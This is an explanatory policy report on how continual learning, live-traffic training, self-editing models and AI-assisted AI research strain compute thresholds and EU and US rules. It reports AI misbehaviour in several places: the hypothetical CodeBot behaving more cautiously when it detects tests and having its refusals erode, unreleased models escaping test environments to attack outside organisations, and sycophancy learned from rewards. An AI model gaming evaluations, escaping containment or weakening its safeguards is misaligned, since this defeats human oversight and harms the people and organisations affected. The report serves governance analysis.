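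Even if updates count cumulatively, a company might avoid the threshold by returning to the original weights every six months. In the example, it would use about 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP each time, just under a third of the original training compute. But if the company couldn't estimate that compute, the threshold would drop to a third of 10²³ FLOP, and it would reach this in 35 updates, or about a week. A real company might also have used some of the compute allowed under the threshold before its first live update, as Cursor did with further pre-training and reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5.

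The Commission had earlier considered a second test, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, but the final guidelines leave it out. Under that test, a company modifying a model without systemic risk would have become a provider if the compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Hacker and Holweg supported this because it would stop companies from splitting up development to avoid the systemic-risk duties. For an original model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined test would have applied after another 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the one-third test applies only after another 3 × 10²⁴.

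Hacker and Holweg also argue that compute alone is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. They would keep the one-third test but add a structured check for new risks, which could make a company a provider even if it used much less compute. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring the change in behaviour by comparing the model's capabilities or individual answers before and after the modification. The GPT-4o episode supports Hacker and Holweg's criticism, since OpenAI traced the sycophancy to its choice of rewards, which a FLOP count doesn't capture.

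### Tests that go out of date within hours

Training on live traffic only slightly weakens compute as a trigger for oversight. If the hypothetical company had trained the original model itself, its total compute would take about four years to grow from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, or about three if the compute for serving the tokens also counted. The rule for downstream companies has a gap, which the Commission could close by stating that the compute for successive updates is added together. In the example, this would add only documentation duties, because the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

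Cursor still tests the model before each release, but a five-hour cycle leaves no time for weeks of expert testing. The release also becomes harder to identify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how companies run A/B tests of updated models on their users. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have a regulated route for real-world tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Composer's customers also test the model and supply its next batch of training data.

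Training on live traffic leaves testers without a fixed model to test, because Cursor may replace a checkpoint within hours. Before each later release, Cursor checks for significant declines from the previous version, so a series of small declines could pass every check. If the tests allowed scores to fall by half a percentage point to account for chance variation, a model that lost 0.4 points in every cycle would always pass but would be about 13 points worse after a week. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would reveal this drift, but only in qualities that the tests measure.

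Dangerous abilities may change very little from one version to the next, because each update is small. During Composer 2's main reinforcement learning run, the changes from each training step compressed to a few gigabytes, for a model with more than a trillion parameters. But small changes can accumulate. At Cursor's fastest pace, an outside evaluator who needed a month for a thorough assessment would be reporting on a model 144 versions out of date.

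## Models that keep learning while in use

Cursor's coding model changes several times a day, but the company updates it in batches and tests each checkpoint before releasing it. A model could also change while it works, with no pause for testing, and each user could end up with a slightly different version. This is continual learning in the strict sense, where experience changes the model's weights. People also use the term for chatbots that save notes about their users, which doesn't change the weights. The difference determines whether anyone can find, delete or reverse what the system has learned.

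### Where a system can keep its experience

| What changes | Can people inspect it? | Can they delete or reverse it? | Is it training in law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The context (text in the current session) | Yes | It disappears when the session ends | No |
| Stored notes and documents | Yes, with access to the store | Yes, one entry at a time | No |
| Small add-on weights for one user or company | Only indirectly, mainly by testing the model | Yes, but only all at once | Probably, as fine-tuning |
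| The main weights | Only indirectly, mainly by testing the model | Only by going back to an earlier checkpoint | Yes |

The last column is an inference from the EU and California rules, whose drafters had developers' training runs in mind.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software adds stored notes and documents to the model's input when they are relevant. Someone can delete a harmful passage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with harmful patterns in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. A company that saves checkpoints can still return to an older one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the model then loses everything it learned after that checkpoint.

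Add-on weights, or adapters, are easier to undo. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the main weights and trains a small correction to them. For a frozen grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 grid and an 8-by-4,096 grid. Those two grids have 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the frozen grid. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Removing the note restores the original recipe, but large changes to the book would take an unwieldy number of notes.

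Adapters also raise a question about compute thresholds. Suppose a company has 10 million users and trains an adapter for each of them every night, on 100,000 tokens of that user's conversations. The main model has 30 billion parameters. The program doesn't have to work out changes to the frozen weights, so training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6:

- one user, one night = 4 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁵ = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
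- all users, one night = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The adapters would together reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 83 nights, although each would take over two million years on its own. The European Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as one model, which is a reason to add up the adapters' compute. But the Commission counts compute because it contributes to a model's capabilities, and training one user's adapter does not make anyone else's more capable.

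### Test-time training and self-rewriting

In test-time training, the program changes some weights to suit a single input, answers, and then discards the change. For example, each puzzle in ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The program makes more examples by rotating and flipping the grids, trains an adapter on them, and uses it to solve the puzzle. *Nested Learning* (2025), a Google paper, groups this with learning from context because the knowledge doesn't outlast the input.

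Test-time training is training by the definition used here, since it changes weights. The EU's total for training compute probably leaves it out, because recital 111 refers to activities before deployment. For testers, it resembles test-time compute. The model returns to its tested weights after every request, but a tester who leaves the feature off tests a weaker model than the one customers use.

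A model can also change its weights permanently without the usual training process. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to edit the weights, run the edited version on practice problems and decide whether to keep the edit. The software blocked backward passes, so the model had to choose the new values by reasoning.

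In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit. Two of the other edits brought significant improvements, and the better one raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. At least part of the gain came from the edited model getting stuck in repetition less often. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. Smaller models from the same family did badly, and the 9-billion-parameter version reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero by editing itself.

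California's phrase "other material modifications" seems broad enough to cover such an edit, but the edit would hardly count toward a compute threshold. Fan and colleagues report that the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one chip. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, five hours is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two millionths of the EU's threshold.

### Why models forget

Developers freeze weights partly because training a neural network on a new task can make its performance on old tasks collapse, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Different tasks share many of the same weights, and the loss measures only the new task, so nothing stops training from changing weights that an old task depends on. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason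 today's language models are largely static.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, which is called replay, or by training only an adapter. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes "spurious forgetting", a reversible kind in which the model keeps the underlying knowledge but stops applying it properly to the task. Freezing the model's bottom layers largely prevents it.

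In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study material. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit, and the program trains an adapter on that list. The updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

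They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The final method scored 43.8% when the model learned 200 passages in one run. In a separate experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a right answer, up from 20% before. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight puzzles in that test, which they had picked because a model of this size could solve them with the best settings.

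SEAL didn't solve forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones. The method is also slow, because each self-edit requires training and testing an updated model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of reinforcement learning used 250 self-edits, which would take two to three hours if run one at a time.

*Nested Learning* addresses forgetting through the model's design. In an ordinary language model, the layers that store most of the knowledge never change during use. The paper replaces each of these layers with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand. New information goes into the fast blocks first. If an update overwrites something there, a slower block may still hold it. The lost knowledge can then return to the fast blocks because training links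 their starting state to the slower ones.

On this view, pre-training is the slowest level of learning, and the paper concludes that such a model has no clear border between training time and test time. Google tested the design, called Hope, partly by rebuilding an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This version was the most accurate on three text-classification tests in which new categories keep arriving, including one with 150 kinds of customer request. The Hope models that Google trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so both versions were far smaller than a frontier model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

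The claim about the border describes the mathematics, and a company could still switch the updates off. It does mean the weights could be frozen in some blocks while others keep updating.

### What companies have released

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

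In December 2025, the law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. The Oxford essay made the same point a month later and described the technique as some way off for frontier models. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, 2026, proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new facts, but still describes deployed models as "largely static". No leading developer appears to have released such a model since.

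Companies sell milder forms of this instead. Chatbots store notes on their users, and Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini models. Cursor's updates to a shared model come closest to continual learning, though a checkpoint doesn't change while someone is using it.

Cost is one obstacle to giving everyone their own weights. A chip works efficiently when it runs the same weights for many requests at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that serving one person from a private copy could be over 100 times less efficient. A large company could generate enough traffic to justify its own copy. Adapters avoid most of this problem because users can share the same frozen base weights.

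### How a safety evaluation expires

If weights change during use, a test result describes a model that fewer and fewer people are using. The Oxford essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, three things could go wrong:

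- Its capabilities drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Its refusals weaken. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so CodeBot learns that giving in leads to satisfied users.
- It learns to recognise tests. Formal questions and systematic probing come to signal an evaluation, and CodeBot behaves more cautiously when it detects them.

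None of this requires an attacker. The essay compares the evaluation to something with a half-life, because each interaction may move the model further from the version described in the report.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the operator's point of view. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so the main drawback of changing the weights after release is "loss of certification" rather than the price of computing.

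The three scenarios aren't equally likely. SEAL's results suggest that capability drift requires more than exposure to relevant conversations. Training on a passage alone raised the score by less than one percentage point, but the model learned much more when it first turned the passage into study material. A continual learner designed to do this could pick up exploitation techniques from its users, while one that trained on raw chats might learn little from a few discussions. However, CodeBot's users also supply corrections, which are a stronger signal than plain text.

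The essay gives no experiment for the third scenario, but it warns that constant evaluation could make matters worse because the model would learn from the tests. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy with its updates switched off. The model might still learn from ordinary users what a suspicious question looks like, but a frozen model could also have learned that in its original training.

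### Does further training weaken safeguards?

Experiments support the second scenario best. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, so training on an unrelated task can disrupt those refusals. *Continual Learning in Transition* reports that when safety-tuned models were trained on a series of new tasks in the TRACE benchmark, their general ability, instruction following and safety behaviour all declined.

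*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measures how a model's loss of safety grows with the amount of further training. The experiment first trained a model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses and 9,000 harmless instructions, then fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The model's harmful score rose with the number of Alpaca examples, although none of them was meant to undermine its safety. The score stayed fairly stable at first, climbed fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off.

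That pattern is a problem for a developer who tests after every small update, because the first results would look reassuring. The effect may differ in size in commercial models, which are safety-trained on far more than 1,000 examples. Alpaca also differs from live traffic, where some users push back against refusals.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied nightly learning from user reactions over much longer periods. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. At night, a judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the program trained an adapter on them while replaying recent lessons. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some lasting a year.

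When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate, frozen judge model that read the user's reactions. One version scored polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results achieved with a judge that knew the true outcome, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of self-judging. The lessons in those runs were still accurate but had become rare.

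The worst case was a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons strongly tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81).

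Kongsilp measured whether the small models completed tasks, not whether they refused dangerous ones, and frontier models may be more robust. But CodeBot's refusals would weaken in the same way, because a user who falsely claims to be a penetration tester will be as grateful for working malware as a real tester would be. The experiment also shows that two weeks of good results can fail to predict the next two months.

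### Who is liable for what a model learns?

Wilf-Townsend considers a case in which a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the product for some time and unintentionally changes it, and it begins to discriminate illegally against clients.

The agent caused the change in one sense, but didn't intend it and may be unable to detect it. The developer understands the model best but no longer controls how it changes. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with its own risks and regulations. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should pay, but he argues that continual learning separates expertise from control. AI labs now mostly have both, which makes them a natural target for regulation. This separation would also weaken rules aimed at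 a developer's overall safety practices, since important changes could happen after the model has left the developer.

The case is easier when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law, because that user should bear some responsibility. But the user may be hard to find or unable to pay damages, and then it is still unclear how much the developer owes for selling a model that people can alter in this way.

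Under the EU's one-third test, the agent in the insurance case wouldn't become a provider, because daily use would never come near a third of the original training compute. On Orrick's reading of the guidelines, the original developer would seem to remain responsible for a version it may never have seen.

With saved versions, an investigator could give the same test applications to the developer's original, the software company's version and the agent's current one, and see which one first discriminates. That wouldn't settle who is legally responsible, because the software company's retraining might have weakened a safeguard that failed only after months of use. The comparison also requires someone to keep copies of each user's weights or a log of the updates, and Wilf-Townsend notes that monitoring individual users' models would raise privacy concerns. If Patel is right about costs, the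 first customers with their own full set of weights will be large organisations, which can afford to test a model and to pay damages, but cheap adapters could bring the problem to small insurance offices too.

### Would written memory be enough?

Companies may be able to get most of the benefit of continual learning without changing a model's weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, would keep recent facts, user preferences and unfinished work outside the model. Only stable patterns would justify updating the weights, and the developer would do this rarely and run regression tests to check for lost abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in *Transformer*, argues that models could transform the world without continual learning.

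Patel thinks there is a limit to what notes can teach. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves written advice for the next. However long the line, he argues, no advice would let the last student play well on the first attempt. The analogy somewhat favours his side, because a new saxophonist starts with no skill, while a language model already has many skills and may only need to learn how a particular office works.

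*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested both approaches, mainly on Qwen3-8B. Methods that changed only the text given to the model fell short in most settings. On a series of three unrelated tasks, a program called GEPA quickly improved the model's answers to financial questions by rewriting its instructions, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once GEPA had adapted the instructions to biology. Notes did better when the work stayed the same, as when a written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step Gmail tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

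Frozen weights didn't guarantee stable behaviour in these tests. In one experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia while keeping others that hadn't. As GEPA wrote new facts into the instructions, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of the methods that trained the weights, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Another weight-training method improved the score on the changed facts without a matching loss on the unchanged ones. These results come from a small model with its reasoning mode off, and a larger one might handle crowded instructions better.

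CodeBot's refusals could weaken through notes as well. If the software saved "this user is a penetration tester and dislikes warnings", a frozen model might refuse less often in every later session. The tested weights would still be in use, but the test report wouldn't describe how the product behaves for that user. The advantage of notes is that an investigator could find and delete that sentence, and the weaker refusals wouldn't spread to other users unless they shared the same notes.

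Checking that the released file is unchanged may not be enough either. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for models stored in a compressed 4-bit format to keep learning without losing their certification. The method restricts updates so that the released file stays exactly the same. An approval tied to that file would formally remain valid, even though the model in use had kept learning after its evaluation.

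## AI systems that help build or improve AI systems

People can also improve AI systems by using models to work on AI itself. An agent may rewrite the software around it, a model may speed up the code and chips used for training, or models may do much of the research for their successor. In iterated distillation, a model's answers become training data for the next model. Here, its output can instead be a new tool, a faster program or an experimental result, and a count of training compute mostly leaves these out.

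### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

A language model works as an agent through its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit it. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system picks an agent, has it analyze its own results on coding tasks and edit its own code, and tests the new version. Versions that still work go into the archive even if they score worse, so a later round can build on a change that didn't help at first.

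The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The underlying model's weights stayed frozen throughout.

All of the computation here is inference. The agent solved two and a half times as many SWE-bench tasks with no increase in the model's training compute, so the change would not count toward any training-compute threshold. A tester who used only the original scaffold would have reported a 20% success rate.

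The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering this case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies that follow the code must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and that the code gives "access to additional tools" and more inference compute as examples. But the company decides which changes are material. Also, the duty falls on the model's provider, who may never learn that a customer has built a better scaffold.

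### Models that speed up training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses Gemini models to improve programs. The models propose changes to the code, software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Like test-time search, it works only where a computer can score the result.

Google DeepMind reported that one program produced by AlphaEvolve, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a company statement that AlphaEvolve made training more efficient for models including those it runs on.

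Gemini's work on the code is inference, since it produces no data or feedback for changing weights. Training comes later, when Google uses the faster code for a new model. That training run takes less time, but its FLOP total may not change, because a faster routine can do the same arithmetic. An agent that found a better learning method would instead add to the algorithmic progress that is already making compute thresholds outdated.

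No compute rule would capture either improvement, but the EU code covers both. Under the code, a company's model report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, and which techniques, including help from other AI models, it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Outsiders could therefore learn that such a loop exists, though the reports are due only when a model goes on the market.

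### Models that do the research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

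In March 2026 the company also asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also somewhat high, because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so these results don't mean a real training run would become 52 times faster.

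Anthropic also had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open research problem. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of commercial size.

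Most of this work is inference, because Claude is writing code, reading logs and suggesting what to try next. Some of the experiments are small training runs. When the company uses the resulting methods to train a new model, that run counts towards the new model's compute total. The European Commission excludes from that total experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them, and it presumably treats experiments run by agents the same way. Much of the new model's ability could therefore come from computation that isn't counted in any total.

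### What slows the loop down

Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can design and train its successor on its own, but its co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". There are good reasons to think progress will be slower than the coding figures suggest.

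One is arithmetic. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest soon takes up most of the time. This is known as Amdahl's law:

- overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose coding takes up 60% of the work of developing a model (f = 0.6) and AI makes it eight times faster (s = 8). The whole job then gets 2.1 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the job would still be only 2.5 times faster. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve. It made one routine 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by just 1%. This implies that the routine had taken up about 5% of the training time.

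At Anthropic, code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. Employees also have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Experiments use chips that a company could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model, and an agent can't make an experiment finish sooner by proposing it faster. Anthropic expects that if AI took over the research entirely, the pace would depend on how much compute was available, or on the speed of finding better ways to use it.

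Judgement is the other constraint. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. On this evidence, Claude could be useful for catching mistakes but would often make a good researcher's decisions worse.

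Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from trying many small improvements, not from rare insights, and that Claude does this kind of work well. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct much more work than before. This argument is plausible, and it fits the survey better than it fits a rapid loop without people. All the figures come from a single company, and several rely on Claude to judge Claude's work.

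### Months of use before release

Even a slow loop is a problem for rules that time their checks to a model's release. A company can start using a new model to write code and run experiments for its successor as soon as the model works well enough, so the model may already have influenced the next one before those checks happen.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel writes that Anthropic began using Mythos internally in February 2026 and released it to the public four months later, in June. Anthropic's account supports this order of events but doesn't confirm the exact gap. Anthropic dates the staff survey about Mythos Preview to March, so employees were using the model at least two months before June. Its charts also mark internal access and release as separate milestones.

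Gaps like this aren't new. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. But a company can now do more with a model in that time. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a company that waits four months to release a model could by then be developing one that handles tasks twice as long.

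Flaws can spread in the same period. Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. A test at release might find such a flaw in the model, but by then the company would also have to examine months of code, training data and experimental results that the model had helped produce.

The version staff use may also differ from the one testers see. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which follow any request, internally and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. They see this internal use as a separate source of risk because it shapes every later product and produces none of the signals, such as user complaints or news reports, that follow a public release.

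Competition could shorten the gap between building a model and releasing it. Patel argues that if models come to learn mainly from their users, a company that holds back its best model for four months would lose four months of learning. Earlier release might let outsiders test the model sooner, but it would also leave the company less time to test it first.

### Do the laws cover internal use?

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. New York has since amended its law, but the version they analysed already followed California's closely. One of the four is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025.

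| Rule | How internal use comes under it | What officials receive | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Putting an AI system into service "for own use" in the EU | The company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summaries, usually every three months | No register of developers, and no way to check the summaries |
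| New York RAISE Act | As in California, if the work takes place at least partly in New York | The same summaries, and a registration every two years | The register lists companies, not their internal models |
| Federal bill | Developers must hand over code, training data and weights on request | Whatever the Department of Energy asks for | The ban on deployment without compliance applies only outside the company |

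Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only internally, to design a successor. If the company is a large developer, California would receive summaries of its risk assessments but no underlying test results, and the public would receive no transparency report. Under the federal bill, the company would not trigger the ban, because it never deploys the model externally. It would have to cooperate if the Department of Energy asked, but the department would first need to know about the model. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because officials need information to establish that a company is covered, but can demand that information only from companies they know are covered.

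The California and New York laws both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it deploys a frontier model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that term. A research team might start with a few experiments in February and depend on the model for most of its work by April, with no clear start to its extensive use. California protects employees who report risks, but only if their jobs involve handling critical safety incidents. New York has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper, although whistleblowers may be the only people who could reveal an undisclosed internal model.

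A model above 10²⁶ operations with a four-month gap should still appear in at least one quarterly summary before its release. That gives California information earlier than a release check would, though only what the company chooses to summarise.

The EU's position is less certain because the AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers it. The Act applies to companies that put an AI *system* into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, but recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do research, so an internal research agent is normally a system, and the model inside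 it should count as placed on the market.

The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly says that using a model for internal processes counts as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a product or service. A company whose model writes most of its product code would struggle to argue that this work is inessential. It might have a better argument for a model that only does research on future products.

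Whether the Act applies also depends on location, and Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU use the system, or if people in the EU use what it produces. The Court of Justice hasn't considered either argument. A recital can help interpret the Act's articles but can't override them.

### The research exemption and the EU inquiries

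The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads both narrowly. A general-purpose model that will later become a product doesn't have science as its sole purpose, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Pistillo separates the two with a test from EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, whereas using an agent to get more work out of a company's chips would be product development.

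Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Some pure science, such as the work at the particle physics laboratory CERN, is enormous, so size is a poor test. Purpose can also change, because if an AI system devised a new way of learning as a scientific experiment, its developer might later build the next commercial model on it. Pistillo gives nested learning, Google's design for models whose parts update at different speeds, as an example of a new way of learning.

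Article 2(8) became a practical issue in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic reported a similar incident in which a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations. Although these models weren't building their successors, both cases raise the same question as the research loop: whether the Act covers what a developer does with a model before release.

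The argument for the exemption rests on the wording of the Act. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters points out that OpenAI's model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, which is the situation Article 2(8) describes. The incident reporting and cybersecurity duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. Companies necessarily run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before a model reaches the market, so the rules leave a gap when the risk of an accident is high. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

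But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

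The companies' reading is the more natural one for a contained test of a model that nobody uses yet. It becomes weaker once the model affects other people's systems, and it would be weaker still if employees were already using the model for daily work. On Pistillo's interpretation, that use would mean the company had put the model into service, so Article 2(8) would no longer apply. The date internal use began may therefore matter more than the release date.

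The European Commission has acted before the legal question is settled. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. According to the Commission, its scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and recursive self-improvement. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests.

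Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that in November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The AI Office is now also paying attention to the automation of AI research itself, and briefed the Act's advisory forum on it that month.

Lawyers also disagree about what the Commission could do if it found a violation. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Four days later, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This matches the powers that Stan describes. But these powers were designed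 for products, and a company can keep using a model internally after the Commission has barred it from the market. A fine or an order to reduce the risk would probably be more effective against an unreleased model.

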